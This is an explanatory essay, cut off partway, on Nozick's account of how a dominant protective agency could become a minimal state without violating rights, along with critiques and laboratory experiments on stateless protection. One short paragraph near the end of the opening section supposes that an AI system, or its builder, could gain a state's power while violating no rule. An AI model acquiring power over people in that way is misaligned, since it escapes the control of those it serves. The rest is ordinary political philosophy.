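# How a Dominant Protective Agency Could Arise Without Violating Anyone's Rights

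## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Robert Nozick (1938–2002) was an American philosopher best known for defending the minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces their contracts, and does nothing else. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, began by asking why there should be a state at all, a question he thought came before every other in political philosophy. He answered with a story in which people without a government hire firms to protect them, one firm comes to dominate each territory, and that firm gradually becomes something that deserves to be called a state. Nobody sets out to found a state, and he claims the process can happen without violating anyone's rights.

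Nozick offered this as a potential explanation, meaning one that would explain the state if the events in it had happened, and not as history. Some anarchists hold that any state *must* violate rights, and one possible route without violations is enough to refute that. But Nozick also said that a state *would* arise this way. His claim therefore combines a prediction about what self-interested people would do with a moral judgement on each thing they do. Evidence about human behaviour bears on the prediction but cannot settle whether the acts are permissible.

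Nozick also chose a favourable setting for anarchy, in which most people respect one another's rights most of the time. Showing that a state is better than a war of all against all would not persuade anarchists, so he started from the best stateless society one could reasonably hope for.

### Locke's state of nature

The setting comes from the English philosopher John Locke, whose *Second Treatise* (1690) described a state of nature, in which people have moral rights but no government. They are still bound by the law of nature, which he thought anyone could discover by reason and which forbids harming another person's life, health, liberty or possessions. Locke reasoned that this law would be pointless if nobody could enforce it, and that among equals, whatever one person may do to enforce it, all may do. Each person may therefore punish wrongdoers in proportion to the wrong, and a victim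 may also take compensation. Locke called this a "strange Doctrine". To those who doubted that anyone had ever lived in a state of nature, he replied that the rulers of independent countries still do, since they have no common judge over them.

The chapter of the *Second Treatise of Government* on the purposes of government lists three defects of the state of nature. People have no settled and known law, no impartial judge, and often no power to enforce a sentence even when it is right. Locke called these defects "inconveniences".

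Nozick took over the list and argued that private enforcement can lead to endless feuds. People who judge their own cases give themselves the benefit of the doubt. They overestimate the harm they have suffered, and anger leads them to punish too much. Excessive punishment violates rights, so the person who suffers it now has a grievance and may retaliate. Even if one side says it has finished, the other can relax only if it knows that the first no longer feels entitled to more, and one person's promise cannot give enough assurance of that. Two people can fall into such a feud even when they agree on all the facts. Meanwhile, a weak person with a good claim against a strong one gets nothing because he cannot enforce it.

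Locke's remedy was for people to agree to form one community and give it their power to punish. He saw that this could leave them worse off than before, because an absolute monarch also judges his own case and has a multitude at his command. Nozick starts from that worry. He says that before anyone calls for a state, we should consider everything people could arrange among themselves, within their rights, to make the inconveniences less frequent or less serious. Only the inconveniences that would still remain count in favor of a state. Firms that sell protection are one of these arrangements.

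### Rights as side constraints

The story can persuade an anarchist only if it uses an account of rights as strict as the anarchist's own. Nozick treats rights as side constraints, which are limits on what an agent may do to others that hold even when breaking one would prevent more violations by someone else. He contrasts this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimize the total of violations, weighted by seriousness, whoever commits them. It therefore allows any act that lowers the total, even one that violates a right. Someone who treats rights as side constraints first rules out every act that would violate a right, then pursues whatever goals he has with the acts that are left.

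The philosopher Eric Mack gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*. W is about to kill X, Y and Z, and A can stop this only by killing B, who threatens nobody. On the goal view, A should kill B, since one killing is fewer than three. On the constraint view, A may not kill B, because although W will commit three terrible wrongs, A's constraint concerns what A does. In Nozick's own example, which is closer to politics, an official punishes a man he knows to be innocent to calm a mob that would otherwise kill people and burn part of a town.

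This can look perverse, because killing one person could sometimes mean fewer killings overall. Nozick answers by appealing to the separateness of persons. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, and the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. Society is not a single being that can trade a loss for a larger gain in this way. If A kills B to save three others, B loses the only life B has and gets nothing in return. So no one may use B like that without B's consent.

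Mack, who is sympathetic to this argument, finds two weaknesses in it. First, a utilitarian can hold that less harm is better than more, whoever suffers it, without believing that society is a giant person. Second, the premise that your gain does not make up for my loss shows at most that I have no duty to sacrifice myself for you. Nozick needs the further claim that anyone who forces the sacrifice on me *wrongs* me, and for that he offers suggestive material but no compelling case. Nozick conceded that the book contains no precise theory of the moral basis of rights. He also declined to say whether a constraint still applies when keeping it would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

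The gap weakens the argument less here than it might elsewhere, because Nozick's opponents in this dispute already accept side constraints. A reader who rejects them can justify the state much more simply, on the grounds that it reduces violence.

The later argument depends on two features of these rights. First, they are negative, which means they protect people from certain treatment but never entitle them to help. I violate none of your rights by declining to defend you, but you violate mine if you force me to pay for your defence. Second, they bind officials exactly as they bind everyone else. Calling itself a government does not permit a group of people to do what each of its members was forbidden to do.

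### The anarchist's charge

Given rights like these, it is hard to see how any state could be legitimate. Nozick credited a long conversation with the economist Murray Rothbard, about six years before the book came out, with arousing his interest in individualist anarchism. Its adherents hold that any state violates individual rights and that people should obtain protection through voluntary arrangements. (The label fits Rothbard loosely. Mack remarks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* that it belongs more properly to writers such as Benjamin Tucker and Lysander Spooner, who distrusted income that did not come from labour. Rothbard had no such qualms, and "anarcho-capitalist" describes him better.)

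Rothbard made the charge in his book *Power and Market*, part of which the Mises Institute reprinted for his centenary as *Defense Services on the Free Market* (Rothbard, 2026). He objects that a state gets its revenue by taxation, which takes property without the owner's agreement, and that it claims a compulsory monopoly of police and courts over some arbitrarily drawn territory. He directed this at people who want a small state to protect property rights, arguing that the agency they propose begins by seizing property. The charge applies even to the smallest and best-behaved state imaginable, because it would still have to tax people and suppress competing protectors.

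Nozick turns the complaint about monopoly into a question. Suppose a man catches the thief who robbed him and exacts a proportionate penalty. State officials do the same thing every day. If the man violates no right, then officials violate his rights when they punish him for it. If he does violate a right, which one is it, and why do the officials not violate it too? A defender of the state cannot reply that officials have special permission, because there is nowhere for that permission to come from. Nozick agrees that a state can have no rights that individuals lacked in the state of nature. This makes his task much harder than Locke's, since he does not rely on a general compact either.

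The complaint about taxation is the easier one to answer, though readers have often missed this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick*, for instance, describes the minimal state as taxing citizens to pay for police and courts, and Nozick invited this reading with an early passage about tax-funded vouchers for protection. Mack argues that the state Nozick later derives does not tax at all. It charges its customers a price that covers the cost of protecting certain people who are not full customers, and no one has to buy. The later chapters of the book support Mack's reading, since the extra cost there falls only on clients who want an agency to shield them from other people's private justice. If Mack is right, the anarchist's case rests mainly on the suppression of rival enforcers.

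### What makes an agency a state

Nozick sets two conditions. A state must have a monopoly over deciding who may use force, and it must protect everyone in its territory.

To meet Nozick's monopoly condition, a state must claim the sole right to decide who may use force and announce that it will punish, as far as it reasonably can, everyone it finds using force without its permission. Nozick does not require an actual monopoly on force, as writers who follow the sociologist Max Weber do, because taken literally that would rule out every country with a mafia. Merely claiming a monopoly is not enough either, since anyone can do that. The protection condition comes from the usual conception of a state, under which people are entitled to its protection whether or not they pay for it.

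A firm that sells protection seems to meet neither condition, because it appears to leave outsiders free to enforce their own rights and it serves only its customers. The anarchist finds the firm acceptable for exactly these reasons. Nozick therefore has to show that the firm will come to meet both conditions and can do so without committing the wrongs that the anarchist says are unavoidable.

In the end Nozick loosens the monopoly condition a little. His dominant firm never claims a right that others lack. Everyone has the right to stop people from punishing wrongfully, but only the dominant firm is strong enough to exercise that right against everyone else. Nozick calls this a *de facto* monopoly, and because it falls slightly short of Weber's standard, he sometimes writes "statelike entity" instead of "state". The distinction is largely verbal, because having the same rights in principle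 makes little difference to someone who wants to punish a thief his own way when the only effective power in the territory forbids it.

### Explaining a state without a founder

Nozick wanted to explain how a state could arise without anyone designing it. Borrowing from Adam Smith, he called this an invisible-hand explanation, which shows how a pattern that looks designed can result from acts that did not aim at it. His main illustration is money. Under barter, someone who has cloth and wants grain must find someone who has grain and wants cloth. It is easier to accept a widely wanted good such as salt, even with no use for it, and trade it for grain later. Each person who does this makes salt more widely accepted, which gives others more reason to do the same. Traders converge on goods that keep well, divide easily and are light to carry, until one of them becomes money. Locke had traced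 the value of gold to a tacit agreement. Nozick replied that no agreement was needed, and he thought Locke had made the same mistake about government.

Such an explanation is appealing because it does not presuppose what it is meant to explain. If we say that people built a state because they wanted one, we presuppose that they already had the idea of a state.

An invisible-hand process can still violate rights. Feuds, for example, grow without anyone planning them and consist largely of violations. Nozick therefore has to show separately that each step is permissible, and what might make a step permissible differs considerably from one step to another.

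### The stages

1. Mutual protection. Neighbours agree to answer one another's calls for help. This rests on consent.
2. Hired agencies. Being always on call is a nuisance, so people pay specialists, called protective agencies, to defend them, judge their disputes and enforce the judgments. This also rests on consent.
3. One dominant agency. Agencies clash over disputed cases, and customers move to the winner, or the agencies agree on common courts. Clients join by consent, though some of the routes Nozick describes run through battles.
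4. The ultraminimal state. The dominant agency forbids independents, the few people who join no agency and enforce their own rights, to punish its clients by methods it considers unreliable. This is force against people who have agreed to nothing, and Nozick claims that it is permissible.
5. The minimal state. The agency compensates those independents for the disadvantage, most cheaply by protecting them against its own clients. Nozick holds that it owes them this. They receive it in return for a ban that they never accepted.

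Summaries of the argument tend not to distinguish clearly between the dominant agency and the ultraminimal state. In Nozick's text, the independents do not consent to the ban, and his discussion of risk and compensation is meant to show that the agency may impose it anyway. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead describes individuals as consenting at every step, which would make anarchism look easy to refute.

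Nozick himself points out a different weakness in the move to the minimal state. Self-interest explains how the monopoly arises, but the people who run an ultraminimal state might decline to pay the compensation they owe. He assumes that they will generally do what morality requires, and admits that one would feel more confident if they had some further incentive. He still counts the explanation as an invisible-hand one, because people who pay compensation are trying to settle a debt to particular neighbours and do not intend to found a state.

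In Nozick's argument, an actor gains a state's power without violating any constraint on its conduct. This bears on artificial intelligence because an AI system built never to perform certain acts, or the company that builds it, might be such an actor. If he is right, someone could check each of its acts, find no violation, and still end up living under its rule.

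## How hired protection leads to one dominant agency

The process begins with neighbours who promise to come when one of them calls for help. Nozick saw two problems with such a group. Everyone is always on call, and any member can summon the rest just by claiming that someone has violated his rights. Some members will be quarrelsome or paranoid, and others may use the group to attack people and call it self-defence. When two members have a dispute, each will call on the same neighbours for help against the other.

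Nozick argued that the group would break up if it stayed out of quarrels among its own members, because those who got no help would form factions, which may fight each other. The policy would also attract people who plan to rob their neighbours. They could join every group in the area first, and then no group would act against them. So the groups that last will have some procedure for deciding whom to support. The procedure could be arbitrary, such as backing whoever complains first, but most people would rather join a group that tries to find out who is right. The group also needs a procedure for quarrels with outsiders, or members who pick fights will draw all the others into them. The neighbours only wanted help against attackers, but these procedures amount to a rudimentary court.

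Division of labour then frees people from being on call. Some take up protection as a job, firms sell policies at different prices, and everyone else buys one. A customer could hire detectives from one firm and take his case to a neutral judge whom both sides respect, much as some people now use religious courts. But Nozick expected a single firm to end up handling detection, arrest, judgment and punishment. He called the reasons obvious and did not give them, though his remarks on why people use state courts suggest he was thinking of enforcement, since a judgment is of little use unless somebody can enforce it on a loser who rejects it.

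The philosopher Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, finds it more plausible that specialised firms would form and that customers would buy bundles of their services, as they do in today's markets for private security and insurance. This changes little in the later steps of the argument, because every bundle must include a firm that uses force, and those firms will clash.

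Some clients might prefer to take revenge themselves. Nozick thought an agency would not have to make them sign away that right. It could refuse to protect a client against counterattack unless it had approved his revenge beforehand, and few people would punish anyone on those terms. Rothbard doubted that agencies would make clients give up private retaliation (*Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, a chapter of his book *The Ethics of Liberty* reprinted in Mises Daily). Nozick wondered in passing whether agencies might instead charge more for protection that included such counterattacks. If so, some private revenge would survive, but only among clients willing to pay the higher price.

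### When two agencies disagree

Several protective agencies start out in the same area. Suppose a client of one says that a client of another robbed him. If the agencies agree on a verdict, little is left to settle except who will carry out the penalty. If they disagree, one agency will try to punish a man whom the other is trying to protect. Nozick thought only three outcomes of such a conflict were worth considering.

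1. The agencies fight, and the same one always wins. The loser's clients have poor protection in any dispute with the winner's clients, so they switch to the winner.
2. Each agency wins the fights near its own headquarters. Clients who live under the other agency's power move house or change agency, and a border forms that is about as peaceful as a border between states.
3. The agencies fight evenly, or foresee that they would, and decide that it costs too much. They agree on a third judge for cases in which their verdicts differ, or on rules about which agency handles which cases.

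Nozick held that all three bring almost everyone in an area under a common system that judges between their claims and enforces their rights.

Fights between agencies may not produce a clear ranking, since A might beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. In a note, Nozick set the reader an exercise about areas where the relation "wins almost all the battles with" is not transitive, but he gave no solution. Customers who leave a losing agency for the one that beat it would soon face a third agency that beats their new protector. The endless fighting would probably make all three agencies willing to accept a common court, though two of them might instead combine against the third.

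In *Note on Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, James Dale Davidson (1977) objected at length to the outcome with separate territories because he could find nothing in the process that would produce borders. Clients near a border can still switch agencies. An agency can open a branch in its rival's area, if necessary by buying a strip of land there, and nobody may forbid the owner to sell. Spreading out also protects the agency's business, since a criminal gang that appears in one town will then threaten only part of it. Davidson therefore expected service areas to overlap. He also asked why, if the stronger agency must absorb everyone it might clash with, it would stop before it covered the earth. Distance partly answers this, because an agency that needs two days to reach a client in trouble offers him much less protection. But an agency weakens gradually with distance, which doesn't explain a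 sharp border.

The three outcomes also differ in how well they support the claim that nobody's rights need be violated. Even if each agency tries in good faith to respect Locke's law of nature, as Nozick assumed, one of them is wrong when two agencies fight over whether a man is guilty. Either people are trying to punish an innocent man, or his protectors are using force against people who are entitled to punish him. Good faith may excuse the mistake, but someone has still suffered force to which he was not liable, so a history free of violations can hardly include many such battles. Agencies best avoid these violations by setting up a common court before they fight, but this is also the route on which it is least clear that one dominant agency appears at all.

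### Why protection might differ from other markets

Economists do not normally expect one firm to take over a market without government help, and Nozick asked why the market for protection should be an exception. He answered that the value of protection is relative. A client buys protection against other people, so its value depends on how strong their protectors are. An agency with fifty guards offers less protection when its rival has five hundred than when its rival has ten.

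Many other goods are relative in this way. Coaching for an entrance exam is worth more to a candidate when the other candidates have none. But coaching firms can exist side by side, because one firm's lessons do not stop another from teaching. When two protective agencies disagree about a case, they cannot both keep their promises, since one can punish the accused only if the other fails to protect him. Nozick added that weaker protection loses value faster as more people buy the strongest kind. Each person who switches is one more person against whom the weaker agency cannot defend its remaining clients. So customers will not settle for a cheaper, second-best agency, and the weaker firms go into what he called a "declining spiral".

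Eric Mack reads Nozick's argument differently. On his reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the larger agency has an advantage because two clients of the same agency can settle a dispute more cheaply than clients of competing ones. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia Individualist Anarchism vs Minimal State*, an essay for the book's fiftieth anniversary, Mack adds that people will want to join the agency most others have joined because familiar, common rules will then govern more of their disputes. On Mack's account, this is why Nozick predicts that one agency or confederation of agencies will come to dominate without coercing anybody.

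Mack's version is gentler than Nozick's own passage, which is about strength and violent conflict and does not mention the price of settling a dispute. It suits the larger argument better, because it lets an agency grow by attracting customers, without winning battles. It is also easier to refute, as a small calculation shows.

### A worked example

This example uses numbers made up for this report. Two agencies in a town charge the same fee. Each resident has one dispute a year, with another resident chosen at random. The burden on him, counting money, time and worry, is 5 if both people use the same agency and 40 if they use different ones, because the agencies then fight over the dispute.

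Let *s* be the larger agency's share of the residents. One of its clients has a probability *s* of being in dispute with a fellow client, so his expected cost for the year is 5*s* + 40(1 − *s*), or 40 − 35*s*. A client of the smaller agency expects to pay 5(1 − *s*) + 40*s*, or 5 + 35*s*. The difference between them is the larger agency's advantage:

35(2*s* − 1)

When the larger agency has a 60% share, its clients are better off by 7 a year. This advantage attracts more clients, which increases it further, to 21 a year at an 80% share.

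If the agencies agree on arbitration and the cost of a dispute between their clients falls from 40 to 8, the same subtraction gives an advantage of only 3(2*s* − 1).

| Larger agency's share | Its advantage per client if the agencies fight | Its advantage per client if they arbitrate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 7 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 21 | 1.8 |

When the larger agency has a 60% share, arbitration allows the smaller one to cancel its rival's advantage by cutting its fee by 0.6. Without arbitration, it would have to cut the fee by 7, or by 21 once the rival's share reached 80%.

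Even with arbitration, the larger agency's advantage of 0.6 would eventually bring it every resident if they cared about nothing else. But they may also care about which agency has politer guards or an office nearby. Suppose their tastes are spread evenly, from people who would pay 10 a year extra to be with the larger agency to people who would pay 10 extra to be with the smaller, and the larger agency again starts with a 60% share. If the agencies fight, its advantage of 7 attracts everyone except those who would pay more than 7 extra for the smaller agency, so its share rises to 85%. Its advantage is then 24.5, which is more than anyone would pay to be with the smaller agency, so it gets the whole town. If the agencies arbitrate, its advantage of 0.6 keeps only 53% of residents, and the shares drift back towards an even split. In this town, one agency takes over only if the extra cost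 of a dispute with an outsider (35 if the agencies fight, 3 if they arbitrate) is more than 10, the most anyone would pay extra for the agency they prefer.

The example also assumes that people quarrel with random strangers, whereas most real quarrels are with neighbours, relatives and business partners. Suppose an agency serves only 5% of the town, but its clients belong to a close community and have 80% of their disputes with one another. Even without arbitration, each client's expected cost is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 40 = 12, the same as for a client of an agency with 80% of the town under random mixing. Small agencies of this kind could last a long time. Davidson imagined agencies for people of Italian ancestry, for communists, for long-haul truckers and for the protection of valuable gems, all affiliated to a single appeals body. The first two would benefit more from this effect than the last,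 because gems are not stolen mainly by other gem owners.

### Whether agencies that share a court are one agency

The libertarian writer Roy Childs (1977) replied to Nozick in *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back*, denying that a federation of cooperating agencies is a monopoly. As Warren reports the argument, calling it one would be like saying that all the farmers in the world together have a monopoly on food. Mack raised the same problem in 1978 and repeats it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Agencies that share an appeals court can still compete on price and on the kind of protection they offer, and there may be too much competition among them for the federation to count as a state.

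Davidson compared the agencies to telephone companies that serve the same town and connect their equipment so that their customers can call one another. Nobody would call these companies a monopoly because of the connection, since none of them can charge a monopoly price. Even some of Nozick's defenders treat this outcome as the doubtful one. Julian Sanchez, in an exchange with the legal scholar Randy Barnett, found it clear enough that the other two outcomes amount to states. Barnett had quoted Childs for the view that agencies with a common system for resolving conflicts form only an emergent order, not a state.

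The worked example further weakens Nozick's argument. His agencies set up a common court because fighting is so expensive. Once the court works, it removes most of that expense, and with it most of the reason for clients to gather in one agency. If arbitration works well, competing agencies survive, so Nozick cannot rely on the high cost of disputes between them to produce a single dominant agency.

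However, Nozick may not need a single seller. He said that in all three outcomes, one *system* comes to judge between people's claims and enforce their rights. Law firms compete for clients, yet the same court can make the final decision in all their cases. The comparison with farmers fails because two farmers can grow wheat without agreeing about anything, but two agencies that reach opposite verdicts on the same man cannot both enforce them. If Nozick needs only a monopoly on final verdicts, it doesn't matter that no agency can charge a monopoly price.

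Still, a promise to arbitrate does not by itself give anyone final authority. A town's twenty agencies could settle all their disputes under 190 separate agreements, one for each pair, and each agreement could name a different arbitrator. The town would then have peace without any person or body having authority over all the agencies. To be the dominant protective agency that the rest of the argument requires, a federation needs a court that can bind every member. Its members must also act together towards outsiders, because in Nozick's next step the dominant agency forbids independents to punish its clients by methods it distrusts. If each member decides for itself which outsiders to tolerate, the federation cannot impose that ban as a single agency.

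Childs and Mack are therefore right that Nozick gave good reasons to expect agencies to settle their disputes peacefully, but very little reason to expect them to become one body.

### Whether the network can shut out competitors

In *Law as a Public Good*, the economist Tyler Cowen (1992) offered a reason to expect that unity, though Nozick would not have welcomed it. Cowen thought that agencies that cooperate to keep the peace could also cooperate against their customers. Bryan Caplan (1993), also an economist, summarizes the argument before replying to it in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"*.

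Agreements among firms to keep prices high usually fail, because each member gains by secretly undercutting the others and the high price attracts new firms. In some industries, though, a firm cannot do business unless its competitors cooperate with it. Caplan calls these network industries. A bank that issues Visa cards, for example, needs Visa's central computer and shops that accept the card. The members of a network can expel a firm that undercuts the others, which would ruin it, and they can refuse to admit newcomers. Cowen held that protection is a network industry, because agencies have to arbitrate with one another. An agreement among protection agencies would also be far more dangerous than one among banks, since the agencies hold nearly all the weapons and could do whatever they liked.

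Anarchists usually say that the agencies would jointly refuse to deal with an outlaw agency, one that helps its clients rob people. Cowen replied that a network able to do this to outlaws could also do it to competitors: "If punishing potential competitors is too costly, punishing outlaws is too costly." Nozick had earlier been less sure that such a refusal would work even against outlaws. He thought that other agencies might unite against an outlaw and that people might boycott its clients, but a boycott depends on knowing who those clients are, and some people would accept the inconvenience for the extra protection. He put more weight on the fact that an open plunderer gets no willing help from its victims, whereas citizens often pay and fight for a state because they believe they ought to.

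Caplan's best reply is that an industry might well succeed in boycotting outlaws but fail to boycott honest competitors, while Cowen assumes that the two are equally hard. Agencies refuse to deal with an outlaw for their own sake, since dealing with violent cheats is dangerous. Game theory calls this a coordination problem, because no agency gains by breaking ranks. Boycotting an honest competitor who charges less is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agency gives up a profitable arrangement for the benefit of the whole industry, so each would rather leave that sacrifice to the others.

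Caplan also doubted that protection is much of a network industry. Credit cards are an extreme case, because a bank that launched a card alone would have to negotiate with millions of shops, but even Visa has to compete with Mastercard and others. He put professional bodies such as the American Economic Association at the other extreme. The association has never managed to rig the market for hiring economists, and if it tried, tenured members might not take it seriously. He placed protection nearer to the professional bodies. Most crime is local, so twenty agencies in Los Angeles would often meet one another and rarely meet an agency from Boston. No two cases are alike, so there is little to gain from processing them centrally, as Visa does with payments. Custom and common law already supply most of the rules. An agency that the network expelled could still patrol streets, guard buildings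 and walk people home.

He admitted that this was somewhat speculative and that he would want to know more about network industries before committing himself to it. The last point is also weaker than it looks. An expelled agency can still guard a client's house, but it cannot offer him a peaceful hearing in a dispute with a neighbour, which is the service that supposedly draws customers to the network. The point is stronger when applied to weapons, because if only arbitration came under one control, many armed guards would still work for someone else.

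Suppose that in the invented town, a dispute with an agency outside the arbitration agreement has to be fought, at a cost of 40 to each client involved, and that arbitration would cost each of them 8. If the established agencies refuse to arbitrate with a newcomer that has 1% of the residents, each of their clients loses an average of 0.32 a year, while each of the newcomer's clients loses 31.68. With a rival that already has 40% of the town, the figures are 12.8 and 19.2. Caplan is right that a boycott hurts the people who carry it out, but it hardly hurts them when the target is small, and new firms usually start small. Established agencies of similar size could therefore compete with one another for years without any new agency getting in.

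The newcomer's best hope is that one established agency defies the others and sells it access to arbitration. The others must then punish that agency by expelling it, and the cost to their clients depends on its size. In a town with six equal agencies, expelling one costs each of the others' clients about 5.3 a year. With twenty equal agencies, it costs 1.6. The threat of expulsion is therefore more credible when the network has many small members, although twenty firms would also find it harder to act together and to notice which of them is cheating. Caplan imagined anywhere from six to twenty roughly equal bargainers, and his argument is stronger with six.

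An agency has less to lose by refusing to arbitrate when it is larger than its rival. On the same figures, if two agencies each have half the town, clients on both sides lose 16 a year after a refusal, and neither agency has much reason to refuse. If one agency has 80% of the town, its clients lose 6.4 and its rival's lose 25.6. A patient larger agency might accept that loss for a few years to get rid of its rival. Nozick's common court depends on agencies that fight about equally well, so it may not last if one becomes much stronger.

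None of this has to violate anyone's rights, since Nozick's rights are negative and nobody owes a newcomer the use of a court. A group of agencies could therefore gain something close to a state's power over a town largely by choosing whom to deal with. But the fights that follow a refusal could violate rights, because the agencies use force on people who may have done nothing wrong.

David Friedman, whose book *The Machinery of Freedom* defends a market in law, denied that a network is needed to keep order. Friedman (1994) answered Cowen directly, and another economist, Robin Hanson (2000), in *Law as a Regulated Private Good*, endorses what he takes to be the main point. Customers will desert an outlaw agency without much coordination among the others. If that is so, there may be no collective weapon for the agencies to turn on their competitors. Hanson also shares some of Caplan's optimism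 that the network would be weak, but he agrees with Cowen that collusion is a serious danger. (Both sides later took the argument further with co-authors, Cowen with Daniel Sutter and Caplan with Edward Stringham.)

Hanson proposes letting private firms provide law under antitrust regulation. This may be sensible policy, but it would not satisfy an anarchist. A regulator that can break up agencies must be stronger than they are, and it would then have final authority over who may use force in the territory.

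### What dominance depends on

Rothbard accepted that a dominant agency could conceivably emerge somewhere but thought it "not very likely", and he accused Nozick of trying to work out what a free market would do by reasoning alone. Warren agrees that stalemates and stable markets are more likely. He points out that this weakens only Nozick's claim that a state *would* arise, since a possible path to dominance is enough to show that one *could*. Nozick knew of the anarchists' optimism. He wrote the argument in 1972, and Rothbard and Friedman each published a book on the subject the following year. Nozick recommended both books but said that neither led him to revise anything.

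Whether Nozick should have revised his account depends mostly on how much disputes between clients of different agencies cost once the agencies have tried to arbitrate. If disputes remain expensive, or if one agency can reliably beat the others and prefers to fight, customers will end up with one agency, roughly as Nozick said. If arbitration is cheap and the agencies are evenly matched, several will survive, and more will survive if people quarrel mainly within their own communities. The surviving agencies could still form a single power, as Cowen feared, but only if they found it worthwhile to shut out newcomers and punish any member that let one in. Nozick gave no evidence on any of these points, and we can learn more about them from laboratory experiments and the history of medieval Iceland than from further reasoning.

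## What experiments and stateless societies show

In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2012) tested Nozick's account with a laboratory experiment. They predicted that people who could form protective groups would waste less on fighting, and that a single group would eventually include everyone.

They recruited 72 students at George Mason University for twelve sessions of six. Each student began with between 19 and 29 units of an imaginary good, with more going to those who did better in a quiz, so that people would feel they had earned their share. A unit left in "earnings" paid its owner a small sum every second. Students could also turn units into offence, to take other people's units, or into defence, but those units earned nothing. An attacker with *o* units of offence succeeded against a target with *d* units of defence with probability *o*/(*o* + *d*), so three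 units against one worked three times in four. The average student made $14.50, compared with the roughly $44 they would have made if nobody had attacked or defended during the 40 minutes.

In six of the twelve sessions, students could form groups. Members automatically shared their defence, could lend one another their offence, and had a private chat room. In the other six, everyone acted alone but could talk in public. Smith and colleagues measured cooperation as the average share of all units held in earnings over a session, which was 27.7% with groups and 35.1% without.

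With only six sessions on each side, this difference is far too small to show that groups made things worse. It also comes entirely from two sessions without groups, in which students agreed to stop stealing and reached 60.6% and 88.2%. The other four sessions without groups ranged from 11.6% to 21.8%. The median, unlike the average, was slightly higher with groups, at about 25% compared with 18% without them. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think groups prevented peace, though they did not reliably bring it about.

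The six sessions with groups went very differently from one another.

| Session | How the groups developed | Units in earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Students turned down nearly all invitations, and few groups formed | 22.7% |
| 2 | Two groups of three agreed on a truce | 34.4% |
| 3 | All six joined one group, went on robbing one another, and split up | 17.6% |
| 4 | Two small groups formed, and one ended with four of the five students still in play | 26.7% |
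| 5 | One group grew to five, and the last student could not break through its defences | 13.3% |
| 6 | A group that had been robbing the others invited them in, and all six joined | 51.4% |

Smith and colleagues rightly concluded that there was no inevitable tendency towards a single group, but in four of the six sessions one group did at some point include everyone still in play, or all but one of them. Peace rarely followed such dominance. The only clear case is session 6, where the group that absorbed the others had first plundered them.

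Session 3 fits Nozick's expectation that a group which stays out of its members' quarrels will break up. In the experiment, a student who attacked a fellow member could not use the group's pooled strength for that attack, but the group could not expel him, and no member took on the job of judging who was in the wrong. Session 2 is closer to what Nozick's critics expect, since two evenly matched groups made peace and never merged.

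Smith and colleagues suspected that groups made students think of outsiders as enemies. Somebody pointed out that they would all earn more if they stopped attacking in every session without groups, but in only three of the sessions with groups. Students who could form groups wrote "they" or "them" about ten times a session, compared with about twice in the other sessions. The most peaceful session had no groups, and the students in it settled old thefts by handing units back. They also pressed one student to give up some units kept in defence, and warned that student not to stand alone against everyone else.

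We can't infer from any of this how honest agencies would behave. Every attack in the experiment was a theft, and everyone could see who had taken what. The students never faced the kind of dispute that Nozick's agencies fight over, in which each agency believes its own client is in the right.

### Protectors who compete for clients

The groups in that experiment had no customers, but *Violence, Access, and Competition in the Market for Protection* (Rogers, Smith and Wilson, 2013) studied protectors who live off the people under them. Its 120 students took part in ten sessions of twelve. In each session, a tournament in a simple counting game picked four students to be "castles", and the other eight were "people".

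A person could produce 10 cents every five seconds, but only while attached to a castle that paid 2 cents towards the output. The castle could capture the person and seize part of the output, but this wasted so much that the castle got at most 4 cents, leaving the person with 0.9. Or it could free the person, who decided how much to hand over and could leave for another castle. A castle could also spend 24 cents to fire a cannonball at a rival and scatter the rival's people. A shield, which cost 2 cents every five seconds, gave each person an even chance of staying put.

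In five sessions, each castle had room for three people, so there were twelve places for eight people. In the other five, each castle had room for only one, so eight people competed for four places.

| | Room for three | Room for one |
|---|---|---|
| Castles' share of what free people produced (second half of the session) | 37% | 72% |
| Cannonballs fired, all five sessions together | 133 | 8 |
| Earnings as a share of the possible maximum | 72% | 91% |

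When castles had to compete for people, the people kept most of what they produced, but the castles fought over them. In one session, a captured student praised his castle in the public chat while privately asking another castle to free him. The rescue failed because his captor had a shield, so he used the other castle's interest to bargain for a bigger share. People lost this leverage when they had to compete for castles. One student asked for better terms, and his castle threw him out in favour of someone who had offered more.

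The sessions with one place per castle were calm largely because of their design, since a castle that already had its one person gained nothing by scattering another castle's. It is more informative that competition among protectors did not stay peaceful when there was something to fight over.

Rogers and colleagues also looked for the collusion that Cowen feared. Castles could talk in private and fire on any castle that undercut the rest, the sort of punishment Cowen had in mind, but they never tried it. Where there was room for three, the castles' takings were not significantly higher than what each could have seized by force. This is weak evidence against Cowen's view, because a session lasted only 33 minutes and real firms have years to build a cartel.

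The experiment could not test whether one protection provider would become dominant, because no castle could hold more than three of the eight people and castles could not merge. The castles also protected people only from one another, so the students who sold protection were the only danger.

### An authority that sets the level of defence

In the early 1970s, several economists argued that people without a government would spend too much on robbing one another and that everyone could gain from an enforcer. Some of their evidence was poor. Powell and Stringham (2009) recount in *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* that one of these economists, Thomas Hogarty, cited brown rats biting each other, the novel *Lord of the Flies*, and a prison camp in the American Civil War.

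Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, tested the idea properly, with 63 students at the University of Pittsburgh in six sessions of 30 rounds. In each round a student chose to be a producer or a predator. Producers divided their time between work and defence, and predators spent all of theirs stealing. The producers together kept this fraction of what they made:

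1 / (1 + 3.4*P*/*D*)

Here *P* is the number of predators per producer, and *D* is the time producers spent on defence divided by the time they spent working. Producers who spent relatively more time on defence therefore protected a larger share of their output but produced less.

In three sessions, ten students made these choices independently. In the other three, an eleventh student, picked at random, began each round by announcing how much time every producer had to spend on defence. This student earned the same as a producer.

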